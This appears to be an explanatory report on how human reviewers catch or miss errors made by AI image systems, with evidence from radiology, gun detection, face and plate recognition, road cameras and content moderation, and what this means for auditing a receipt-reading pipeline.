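Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The review also describes the best-known experiment on images, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023).

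In one study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
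|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions may have improved the figures in the middle column. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by comparing how nine readers each judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a normal widening of a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

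Inexperienced readers rated such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Nine readers are too few to establish that the AI doesn't sway very experienced readers. In the mammogram study, nearly half of the very experienced group still got the grade right when the suggestion was wrong. Both experiments support giving the hardest images to the most experienced reviewers.

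Warning reviewers that an AI system is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for ultrasound specialists, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. It also describes a pathology experiment in which AI help improved accuracy overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

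When the photo is sharp, a clerk reading a receipt total should be harder to mislead than a radiologist, because the task requires no specialist training. But the gate mostly sends clerks doubtful photos. If a digit could be a 3 or an 8 and the screen already shows "$43.20", the clerk may be inclined to read it as a 3.

An operator can measure how often reviewers accept a model's wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts a wrong answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. By the same rule, if a model reads a printed total of $48.20 as $43.20, a clerk who approves $43.20 has followed the model, while one who types $46.20 has misread the photo. Hiding the model's answer could prevent only the first kind of error.

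### The prevalence effect

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images modelled on baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

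In the receipt pipeline, this effect should be weaker in the review queue than in the random audit. About 18% of the flagged receipts are wrong, so clerks find an error every few minutes. Only 1.33% of the accepted receipts are wrong, so an auditor can check 75 in a row without finding an error. If auditors miss 30% of the errors, they find about 9 of the 13 in a daily sample of 1,000 receipts. The operator would then estimate an error rate of 0.9% instead of 1.33%.

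Experiments often show reviewers more errors than they would see at work, which can make them look more alert than they would be there. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the AI's suggestion was wrong for 30% of the 40 main mammograms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the effect of prevalence itself. They had radiologists read old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and compared these readings with the original assessments from ordinary screening. A company can run a similar test by giving clerks the same receipts once in a batch with many errors and once in a batch with few.

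### How much reviewers' skill varies

People make mistakes even when no suggestion misleads them. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch the errors of face-recognition algorithms. These algorithms score how similar two photos are and report a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match is a reported match between photos of two different people.

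The researchers searched nearly nine million pairs of photos for false matches by four commercial algorithms. They then asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person. The volunteers didn't see the algorithm's decision, so the test measures skill rather than automation bias.

Volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest threshold setting, where an algorithm wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They missed 21% at the strictest setting, where it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million pairs. A stricter algorithm makes fewer false matches, but the remaining ones involve strangers who look so alike that people also struggle to tell them apart.

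The strict setting still leaves fewer errors overall. Among a million pairs of strangers, a threshold with a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and at the volunteers' rates nearly 90 of them would get past a reviewer. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 produces 10, and about two would get past. An operator who upgrades the model in a receipt pipeline may likewise find that clerks catch a smaller share of its errors, even though total errors fall. Calculations for the new model should therefore not use the clerks' old catch rate of 80%.

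The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the true matches. Some of this caution probably arose because three quarters of the test pairs showed different people. In ordinary identity checks, most pairs are genuine, so reviewers might reject fewer true matches but accept more false ones. The test also used the most similar pairs at each setting, which made it harder than everyday work.

The share of false matches that volunteers failed to catch also differed nearly twofold between the four algorithms, though their accuracy was comparable. A buyer who compares only the algorithms' own error rates would miss this difference.

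Skill also varies between people. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) used 329 standardised photos to compare people's judgments of how similar two faces are with those of six commercial and open-source algorithms. Nearly 4,000 people took part and also completed a standard test of face recognition (CU Boulder Today, *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026). People who were better at recognizing faces agreed with the algorithms at least 15% more often, depending on the algorithm (University of Notre Dame, *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*). For some algorithms, agreement also depended on whether people were comparing Black or white faces.

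Dobolyi concludes that an organisation should measure how good its reviewers are, just as it measures a model. That seems right, but agreement about similarity is not the same as catching errors. A skilled reviewer who sees faces much as the algorithm does may accept the same lookalikes, just as two similar models can make the same mistakes. A test for reviewers should therefore use the algorithm's actual errors, as in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues.

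An average can hide large differences among clerks. If half of the receipt clerks correct 95% of errors and the other half correct 65%, the average is still 80%, but the weaker half approves 315 of the 360 errors that get through. The expensive hotel bills could go to the stronger half at no extra cost.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

A reviewer's correct decision can also have no effect. On October 20, 2025, an Omnilert gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a 16-year-old student holding a bag of crisps. The system analyses footage from the school district's 9,500 cameras. Trained staff check each alert and either validate it, which means calling the police, or cancel it.

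The Banner published the school officials' timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

The student told WMAR that officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). The principal had not seen the cancellation. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert had sent the alert to 15 people at once, ten of them in the police department, The Banner reports. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing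 the cancellation.

The investigators found no bias in the software, which had reacted to the position and movement of the student's hand. His grandfather disputes this and believes race played a part. The investigators couldn't confirm that administrators had received the training the district described, because nobody supplied attendance records. They recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year.

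Better training might have helped, but the main fault was that cancelling an alert did not withdraw it. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists the belief that human operators have the authority to decide as a flawed assumption. Kenwood staff had the authority to cancel an alert, but the principal could still act on it 11 minutes later.

One remedy is to send alerts to the reviewers first, and to everyone else only after the reviewers confirm a gun. That would have delayed a warning about a real gun by up to two minutes, which could lead to more deaths in a shooting. A milder remedy is to replace the alert with the cancellation on every screen, so that nobody can open the video without seeing the cancellation. The effort is worthwhile because most alerts are false alarms. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and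 fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

In November 2026, students sued Omnilert, the school system and the county, according to *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026). The students allege that none of the officers who came had looked at the footage, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. Bureau of AI also reports that the principal's message described the object as "maybe not" a gun.

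An expense system can fail in the same way if a clerk enters a correction as a comment while the payment software still uses the model's value. The correction should overwrite that value, and the software should hold the payment until the review is complete.

### Arrests after a face match

Police often search for a suspect by comparing a photo with a large database of faces. The software returns likely matches, and an officer should check them and look for other evidence before making an arrest.

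In 2023, police arrested a Florida man for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they rejected his alibi because of a facial recognition match. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. According to the complaint, police "let an error-prone artificial intelligence system stand in for an investigation". CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. We can't calculate an error rate from this count, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many wrongly arrested people never cleared their names.

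Comparing the two photos again after a face search is a weak check, because the search selects lookalikes. If software with a false-match rate of one in a million compares a photo with ten million strangers, it returns about ten false matches, all of people who resemble the suspect. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, untrained volunteers missed a fifth of the hardest false matches, even though those came from a database of only about 2,000 people. An alibi doesn't depend on how similar two faces look, so it can reveal an error that both the software and the officer would make. A card record can expose a fake receipt in the same way.

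### What four changes to the review would have to achieve

To try to catch some of the 360 errors that clerks now approve, the receipt company could hide the model's answer until the clerk types a total, give clerks more time, add a second clerk, or mix in receipts with known errors. The table is based on the assumption that typing a total first takes 50% longer than checking the model's answer.

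| Change | Extra cost per day | Extra errors it must catch to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the model's answer until the clerk has typed the total | $2,500 | 100 |
| Give clerks two minutes per receipt instead of one | $5,000 | 200 |
| Have a second clerk check receipts that the first left unchanged | $4,280 | 172 |
| Mix in 100 receipts with known errors | $50 | 2 |

Hiding the AI's answer has the most direct support. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm experiment judged the scans much better when they didn't see the AI's false findings. But those readers never saw the AI's answer, whereas a clerk would see the model's value after typing their own. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their grades. Some changed a grade because the AI had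 pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. An expense system can avoid this deference by never asking the clerk to reconsider. If the two values differ, the software sends the photo to another clerk, who sees neither.

The value of a second clerk depends on how often the two clerks miss the same errors. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025), a paper on combining people with face-recognition algorithms, cites earlier work in which pairs of people outperformed individuals at matching unfamiliar faces. If the second clerk independently catches 80% of the remaining 360 errors, the extra check catches 288 and saves $2,920 a day after paying for the reviews. It catches only 144 and loses money if the second clerk misses 60% of what the first one missed. The second clerk is more likely to judge independently if they can't see that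 a colleague has already approved the receipt.

Known errors are mainly useful for measuring how many errors each clerk catches. With 21 clerks, 100 known errors a day give each clerk about 70 in three weeks, enough to estimate that clerk's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. They should be real mistakes by the current model, including hard ones, and the software must block their payments. Adding 100 known errors to the random audit's sample of 1,000 would also raise the share of wrong receipts from 1.3% to about 10%. That could help the auditors, because Wolfe's volunteers missed about half as many targets at 10% as at 1%. The auditors' catch rate on known errors can also be used to estimate how many other errors they missed. If they find 80 of the 100 known errors and 10 others, the original sample probably contained 12 or 13 errors.

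Giving reviewers more time has the weakest support of the four. The *TechDispatch* recommends allowing them enough time, and a clerk who must approve a receipt every ten seconds can hardly compare every field. But the volunteers in the face-matching test had no time limit, and most finished all 12 pairs within about ten minutes, or 50 seconds per pair, and still missed many false matches. Before doubling the time for everyone, the company should try it with a few clerks and count how many more known errors they catch.

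### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

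Awareness is probably the weakest of these safeguards, because clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice after a warning. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a person's face in a database. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not cover a case like the Florida arrest.

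Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed this. The new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A program that only reads totals from expense receipts probably falls outside both groups, so these safeguards would be voluntary for its operator.

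## What have image pipelines in service shown?

Hospitals, road authorities, police forces and online platforms run image pipelines on a large scale, and some have published counts for each stage. Most of these pipelines use purpose-built image models instead of vision-language models. A purpose-built model detects one kind of thing, such as a tumour, a phone in a driver's hand or the characters on a number plate, and returns a score or a short code. It can't make up an invoice number, and its accuracy can't be used to estimate how often a vision-language model misreads a receipt.

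The evidence about the rest of the pipeline does carry over. With any type of model, the share of flags that are false depends heavily on how rare the target is, and a missed case usually stays unknown unless someone looks for it.

### Fewer human readings in Swedish breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether one is enough for most women. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to an AI-supported procedure (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

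In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to finish reading the images before switching on the program's marks around suspicious areas. The program gave no score for 0.7% of the examinations, mostly because of software failures, and those went to ordinary double reading.

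To count missed cases, the trial followed the women for two years and recorded interval cancers, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
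|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so for the AI-supported group it is 338 / (338 + 82). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in that group, with almost the same number of false alarms. Few image pipelines have had a test this strong, because few operators can compare randomly assigned groups and then check for missed cases over two years.

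The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be chance, although Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial showed that AI-supported reading is unlikely to raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 18%, just inside the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031) and comes mainly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening.

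The benefit to the women of finding those 76 cancers is less certain. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the groups should have differed by far more than 11 interval cancers. Many would probably have appeared later, so finding them early may have helped. Some might never have done harm, in which case treating them was needless. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least dangerous type of early tumour, low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, which suggests that harmless cancers don't make up most of the 76.

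The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of reading errors. Radiologists overlook or misjudge some of these tumours, but dense tissue can hide others, and some develop with only minor signs, as *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of reading low-risk images less, because radiologists in the AI-supported group also saw the scores and the marks, either of which could have helped them find more cancers. The researchers wanted the scores to make radiologists less suspicious of low-risk images and more alert to high-risk ones. But the radiologists didn't simply follow the program. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

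A radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial supports cutting human checks on low-risk images in a receipt pipeline from two to one, but not removing them entirely. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using MASAI's screening method.

### Is there evidence for reading mammograms without a radiologist?

The closest evidence comes from another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in 2023 that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists in that study. However, two radiologists still read every examination, without seeing the AI's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

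A person read every woman's images, so the "AI alone" result is a calculation of what would have happened if only the program had chosen examinations for that meeting. The study can't show how radiologists at the meeting would behave if every case came from a program and no colleague had seen the images first.

### Eye screening and the "not gradable" answer

Some eye-screening systems give a result without a doctor. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, so people with diabetes need regular photos of it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen these photos for damage without a clinician interpreting them.

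Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. It detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others. Specialists graded separate, more detailed images of the same people, so the researchers could count the cases the system missed. The system could grade the photos of 96.1% of participants, and for the rest it reported that image quality was too low, which in a pipeline is a visible failure.

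The share of gradable photos can be much lower in ordinary clinics. In a 2020 paper, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied a different system in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses took the photos, and the system returned a result within minutes, whereas patients had previously waited weeks for a specialist's reading. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so their photos were worse than those Google had used in development.

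The system was right to reject photos it couldn't read, but patients whose photos were rejected had to see a specialist at another site, sometimes a long journey away, even when the nurse thought the visible part of the retina looked healthy. Teams running other pipelines should measure the rejection rate where people take the photos, because a test on good images won't predict it.

Later results from Thailand were better. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on 7,651 patients at nine sites in the national screening programme. The system caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who checked the same photos.

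By mid-2023, a Google system in India had screened more than 600,000 patients at 45 sites. Experts then regraded a sample of about 1% and found that the system had caught 97% of the severe cases. The sample included patients whom the system had cleared, so the experts could find disease it had missed, just as a random audit of accepted receipts can find silent errors. The 97% applies only to gradable photos, so an operator also needs to know how many patients with rejected photos later saw a specialist.

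### Phone and seatbelt cameras in Australia

Australian road authorities photograph drivers from above and use image-recognition software to look for phones and unfastened seatbelts. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage of Queensland's programme in 2024. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office published similar figures for Victoria in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026).

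| Stage | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, per 1,000 vehicles, July 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks the image | 208.4 million assessments | 1,000 |
| Contractor's staff review it | 2.7 million | 147 |
| Officials or police review it | 137,000 | 7 |
| Driver receives a fine | 114,000 | 6 |

The first two rows aren't directly comparable, because Queensland can count several assessments for one vehicle. In both states, the contractor's staff then rejected about 95% of what the software flagged. As with fake receipts, the target is rare and most flags are false, so the accuracy of the fines depends on the reviewers.

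In Queensland, one person at the contractor and two officials must look at a photo before a driver is fined. In Victoria, two of the contractor's staff judge each likely offence independently, and a team leader settles disagreements. The contractor gives a wallet as one example of an object that staff could mistake for a phone.

Nobody reviews most of the images that the software rejects. Queensland's transport department checks every week that the software's results agree with human assessments, but nobody can tell from the counts for each stage how many offences were among the other 205.7 million assessments. One missed offence in every 10,000 of those assessments would mean about 20,600 a year. The contractor's staff could miss some too, because only 5% of the images they see go any further, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are that rare (the prevalence effect).

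Victoria's privacy rules make missed offences harder to count. The operator has 24 hours to delete an image that the software rejects, or six months if it needs the image for monitoring. VAGO found that the responsible department had kept some images too long while measuring the software's accuracy. A pipeline operator under similar rules should plan the audit sample before launch, because images of missed cases may be deleted within a day.

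The department also lost track of the software. In March 2024 it approved a new version, which the contractor tried on two cameras, but it has no records of what happened after May. It couldn't be certain which version was running until it approved another in December 2025, so nobody could have said which version an accuracy test from that period measured. VAGO also found that the department accepted some of the contractor's performance figures without checking them.

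### What appeals can show about accuracy

In Western Australia, drivers received more than 53,000 seatbelt fines in the first six months after similar cameras went live. Bunch, in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*, reports that drivers appealed 3,381 of them and that the state withdrew about 2,050. The police minister said that the withdrawn fines were less than 4% of the total and that "the vast majority of fines are accurate".

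The appeals don't support that conclusion. The 4% figure is right only if every unappealed fine was correct, and some drivers may have paid a wrong fine to avoid the trouble of appealing. Applying the 61% success rate of appeals to all fines would be just as misleading, because drivers who know they were guilty seldom appeal. The error rate among the roughly 49,600 unappealed fines is unknown, and checking a random sample of them would give a much better estimate than either percentage.

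Some fines were withdrawn for reasons other than a misread photo. The state waived some when a driver had received several in one day for the same offence. WhichCar later reported that police had also dropped hundreds because they had trouble proving that drivers knew their passengers weren't properly belted. By then drivers had overturned about 5,700 of more than 81,000 fines, or 7%. The rise from 4% could mean that the fines had become less accurate or that appeals had caught up with earlier fines.

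### Plate readers and rare targets

A plate reader photographs passing cars, reads the plates and compares them with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts from Flock Safety cameras and reported that 1,011 (71%) were misreads.

This can be true even if Flock's accuracy claims are right, because very few passing cars are wanted. Those claims have ranged from 93% to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town*. If a million cars pass, four of them wanted, and the software misreads 7% of the plates, there are 70,000 misreads. If one in 7,000 of those happens to match a plate on the list, the police get ten false alerts. Even if the cameras read all four wanted plates correctly, 10 of the 14 alerts (71%) are false. At 99% accuracy, the same traffic would produce only one or two false alerts.

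Flock blamed the setup in Roseville, where the cameras were older models, were mounted higher and farther from the road than it recommends, and captured only the backs of cars. This setup is a plausible case of distribution shift and a reason to measure accuracy at each site. Carscoops (2026) reports that internal emails show Flock's engineers working on recurring accuracy problems.

Some errors were also consistent. The cameras kept reading an 8 on one resident's plate as a 9, which triggered an alert each time, so officers learned to ignore alerts for that car. Reading the plate again would not have corrected the error. Officers who ignore these alerts might also ignore a real one if the car with the listed plate drove past.

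Roseville requires a dispatcher to compare the photo with the listed plate and an officer to confirm the plate by sight before a stop. The police department reports that no misread led to a stop or an arrest. Jalopnik notes that the cameras also failed to alert officers to some wanted vehicles, but the department's figures cover only the alerts the cameras sent.

Elsewhere, misreads have led to dangerous stops. In April 2024, a camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 as a 2, and officers held an innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In February 2026, a misread digit in Sherwood, Arkansas, led officers to order a couple out of their car at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back.

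Both cases come from *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), a review of press reports and court records by the Institute for Justice, which is suing two cities over their cameras. The review found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which a plate-reader error harmed an innocent person. In nearly two thirds of those cases, officers pointed guns before they realised the mistake. The group's online list has since grown, but the true number is unknown because no comprehensive record exists. The group found only one place that regularly publishes such errors, Oak Park in Illinois. There, a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert typically ended with police releasing the driver because of a data problem.

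Machine misreads caused only about a third of the cases in the review. Most of the others involved people who entered the wrong plate, left a recovered car on the list or misunderstood an alert. An audit by the Los Angeles police inspector general also found false alerts on correctly read plates. It covered two months of 2025, in which the city's cameras read 210.5 million plates. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct plate matches and then found that the cars weren't stolen. The headline says police pulled people over, but the quoted passage doesn't establish that they stopped all 161 cars.

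The police recovered 337 stolen cars in the same two months, so there was about one such false alert for every two recoveries. The cameras had read the plates correctly, so a better image model would not have prevented any of these false alerts. An expense system has the same problem if it compares a correctly read receipt with an outdated list of approved merchants. An audit should therefore check the final decision as well as the reading.

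### Moderation error rates in the European Union

Large online platforms use software to remove posts and close accounts, often before a person has reviewed them. The European Commission explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires these platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the Commission's notice *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

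Earlier reports were hard to compare because the law doesn't define an error. Tech Policy Press found that TikTok counted a removal as an error if it restored the video or advertisement after an appeal, and counted everything else as accurate. X reported how often it overturned suspensions, including those decided by people. It can also be unclear which service the data covers. In its *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), Meta says it could not always provide data for Instagram alone.

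An error rate can depend heavily on its denominator. By TikTok's method, the Western Australian cameras had an error rate of about 4%, the share of all fines that the state withdrew. Dividing the withdrawn fines by the number of appeals instead would give 61%. A platform can also lower its error rate under TikTok's method without improving its decisions, by making appeals harder to file.

Many complaints about platforms' decisions succeed. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog post, Maynard added up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Very large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million internal complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decision in 17.7 million (39%). These totals cover text, video and search results as well as images, and they don't separate automated decisions from human ones, so they can't be used to calculate an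 error rate for image models.

Precision and recall would be more useful measures. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed. Appeals concern only posts that the platform acted on, so they measure precision incompletely and recall not at all. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that in 2019 experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish both measures. The experts wrote that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Facebook gave a non-committal reply, although it already used such measures internally.

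People who report posts can reveal some of the missed cases. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, settles disputes about six services, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Users can challenge a decision to leave a post up as well as a removal (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). In the year to March 2026, it reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to take down reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them, including 83% of TikTok's, according to Courthouse News.

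The 70% figure doesn't mean that platforms miss 70% of hate speech. Clear mistakes are probably overrepresented, because people had already reported these posts, lost, and cared enough to take the case to an outside body. Estimating recall would require a random sample of posts that stayed up. Such sampling is feasible, since Meta has sampled what users viewed and published estimates of how often they see certain kinds of banned content.

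### A father's photos and a closed account

In 2022 The New York Times described a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to his Google account, and Google's software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google closed the account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photos and phone number. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime. He sent Google the police report, but the company didn't restore the account.

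The software was right that the photo showed a naked child but wrong about why it was taken, which could not be determined from the image alone. Google said that its staff review such flags, but a reviewer who sees only the photo cannot tell its purpose either. The message from the clinic would have explained it.

As with the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County, a person reached the right conclusion but the system did not act on it. Complaints can correct errors only if someone with the authority to reverse the decision is willing to look at outside evidence. If an appeal fails, TikTok's method also counts the original decision as accurate.

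### Which errors come to light

An error usually comes to light if the person it affects knows about it and has a reason to object. That is true of a driver fined because a wallet was mistaken for a phone, but a driver who was on the phone and wasn't fined has no reason to write to the police.

An operator who relies on complaints can therefore make a system worse without noticing. Suppose a camera programme wrongly fines 1,000 drivers a year and misses 10,000 offences. A stricter threshold for issuing fines cuts the wrongful fines to 500 but raises the missed offences to 20,000. Complaints fall by half, and the drop in total fines can look like better driving.

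It is hard to tell from Victoria's figures whether fewer people are breaking the phone and seatbelt laws or the cameras are missing more of them. A government website reports that the share of road users breaking these laws fell from 0.69% to 0.47% between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025. But in surveys that VAGO cites, 52% of drivers admitted using a phone in both 2022 and 2024. The two measures cover different behaviour and different years, so both could be right. But if the website's figure counts only the offences that the cameras caught, missing more offences would also lower it.

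False alarms can be harder to notice than misses. In breast screening, a missed cancer often grows until a doctor diagnoses it. But a woman treated for a tumour that would never have harmed her can't know the treatment was needless, so she won't complain. Her case also counts as a success in the trial's sensitivity figure.

Hidden errors can take a lot of work to find. MASAI's researchers had to follow more than 100,000 women for two years to count 175 interval cancers. Missed offences on road cameras are easier to find, because people can check a random sample of the images that the software rejected. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 of Queensland's rejected assessments contains an offence, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 of them and find no offences. That is roughly 1% of the 2.7 million assessments that the contractor's staff already review each year.
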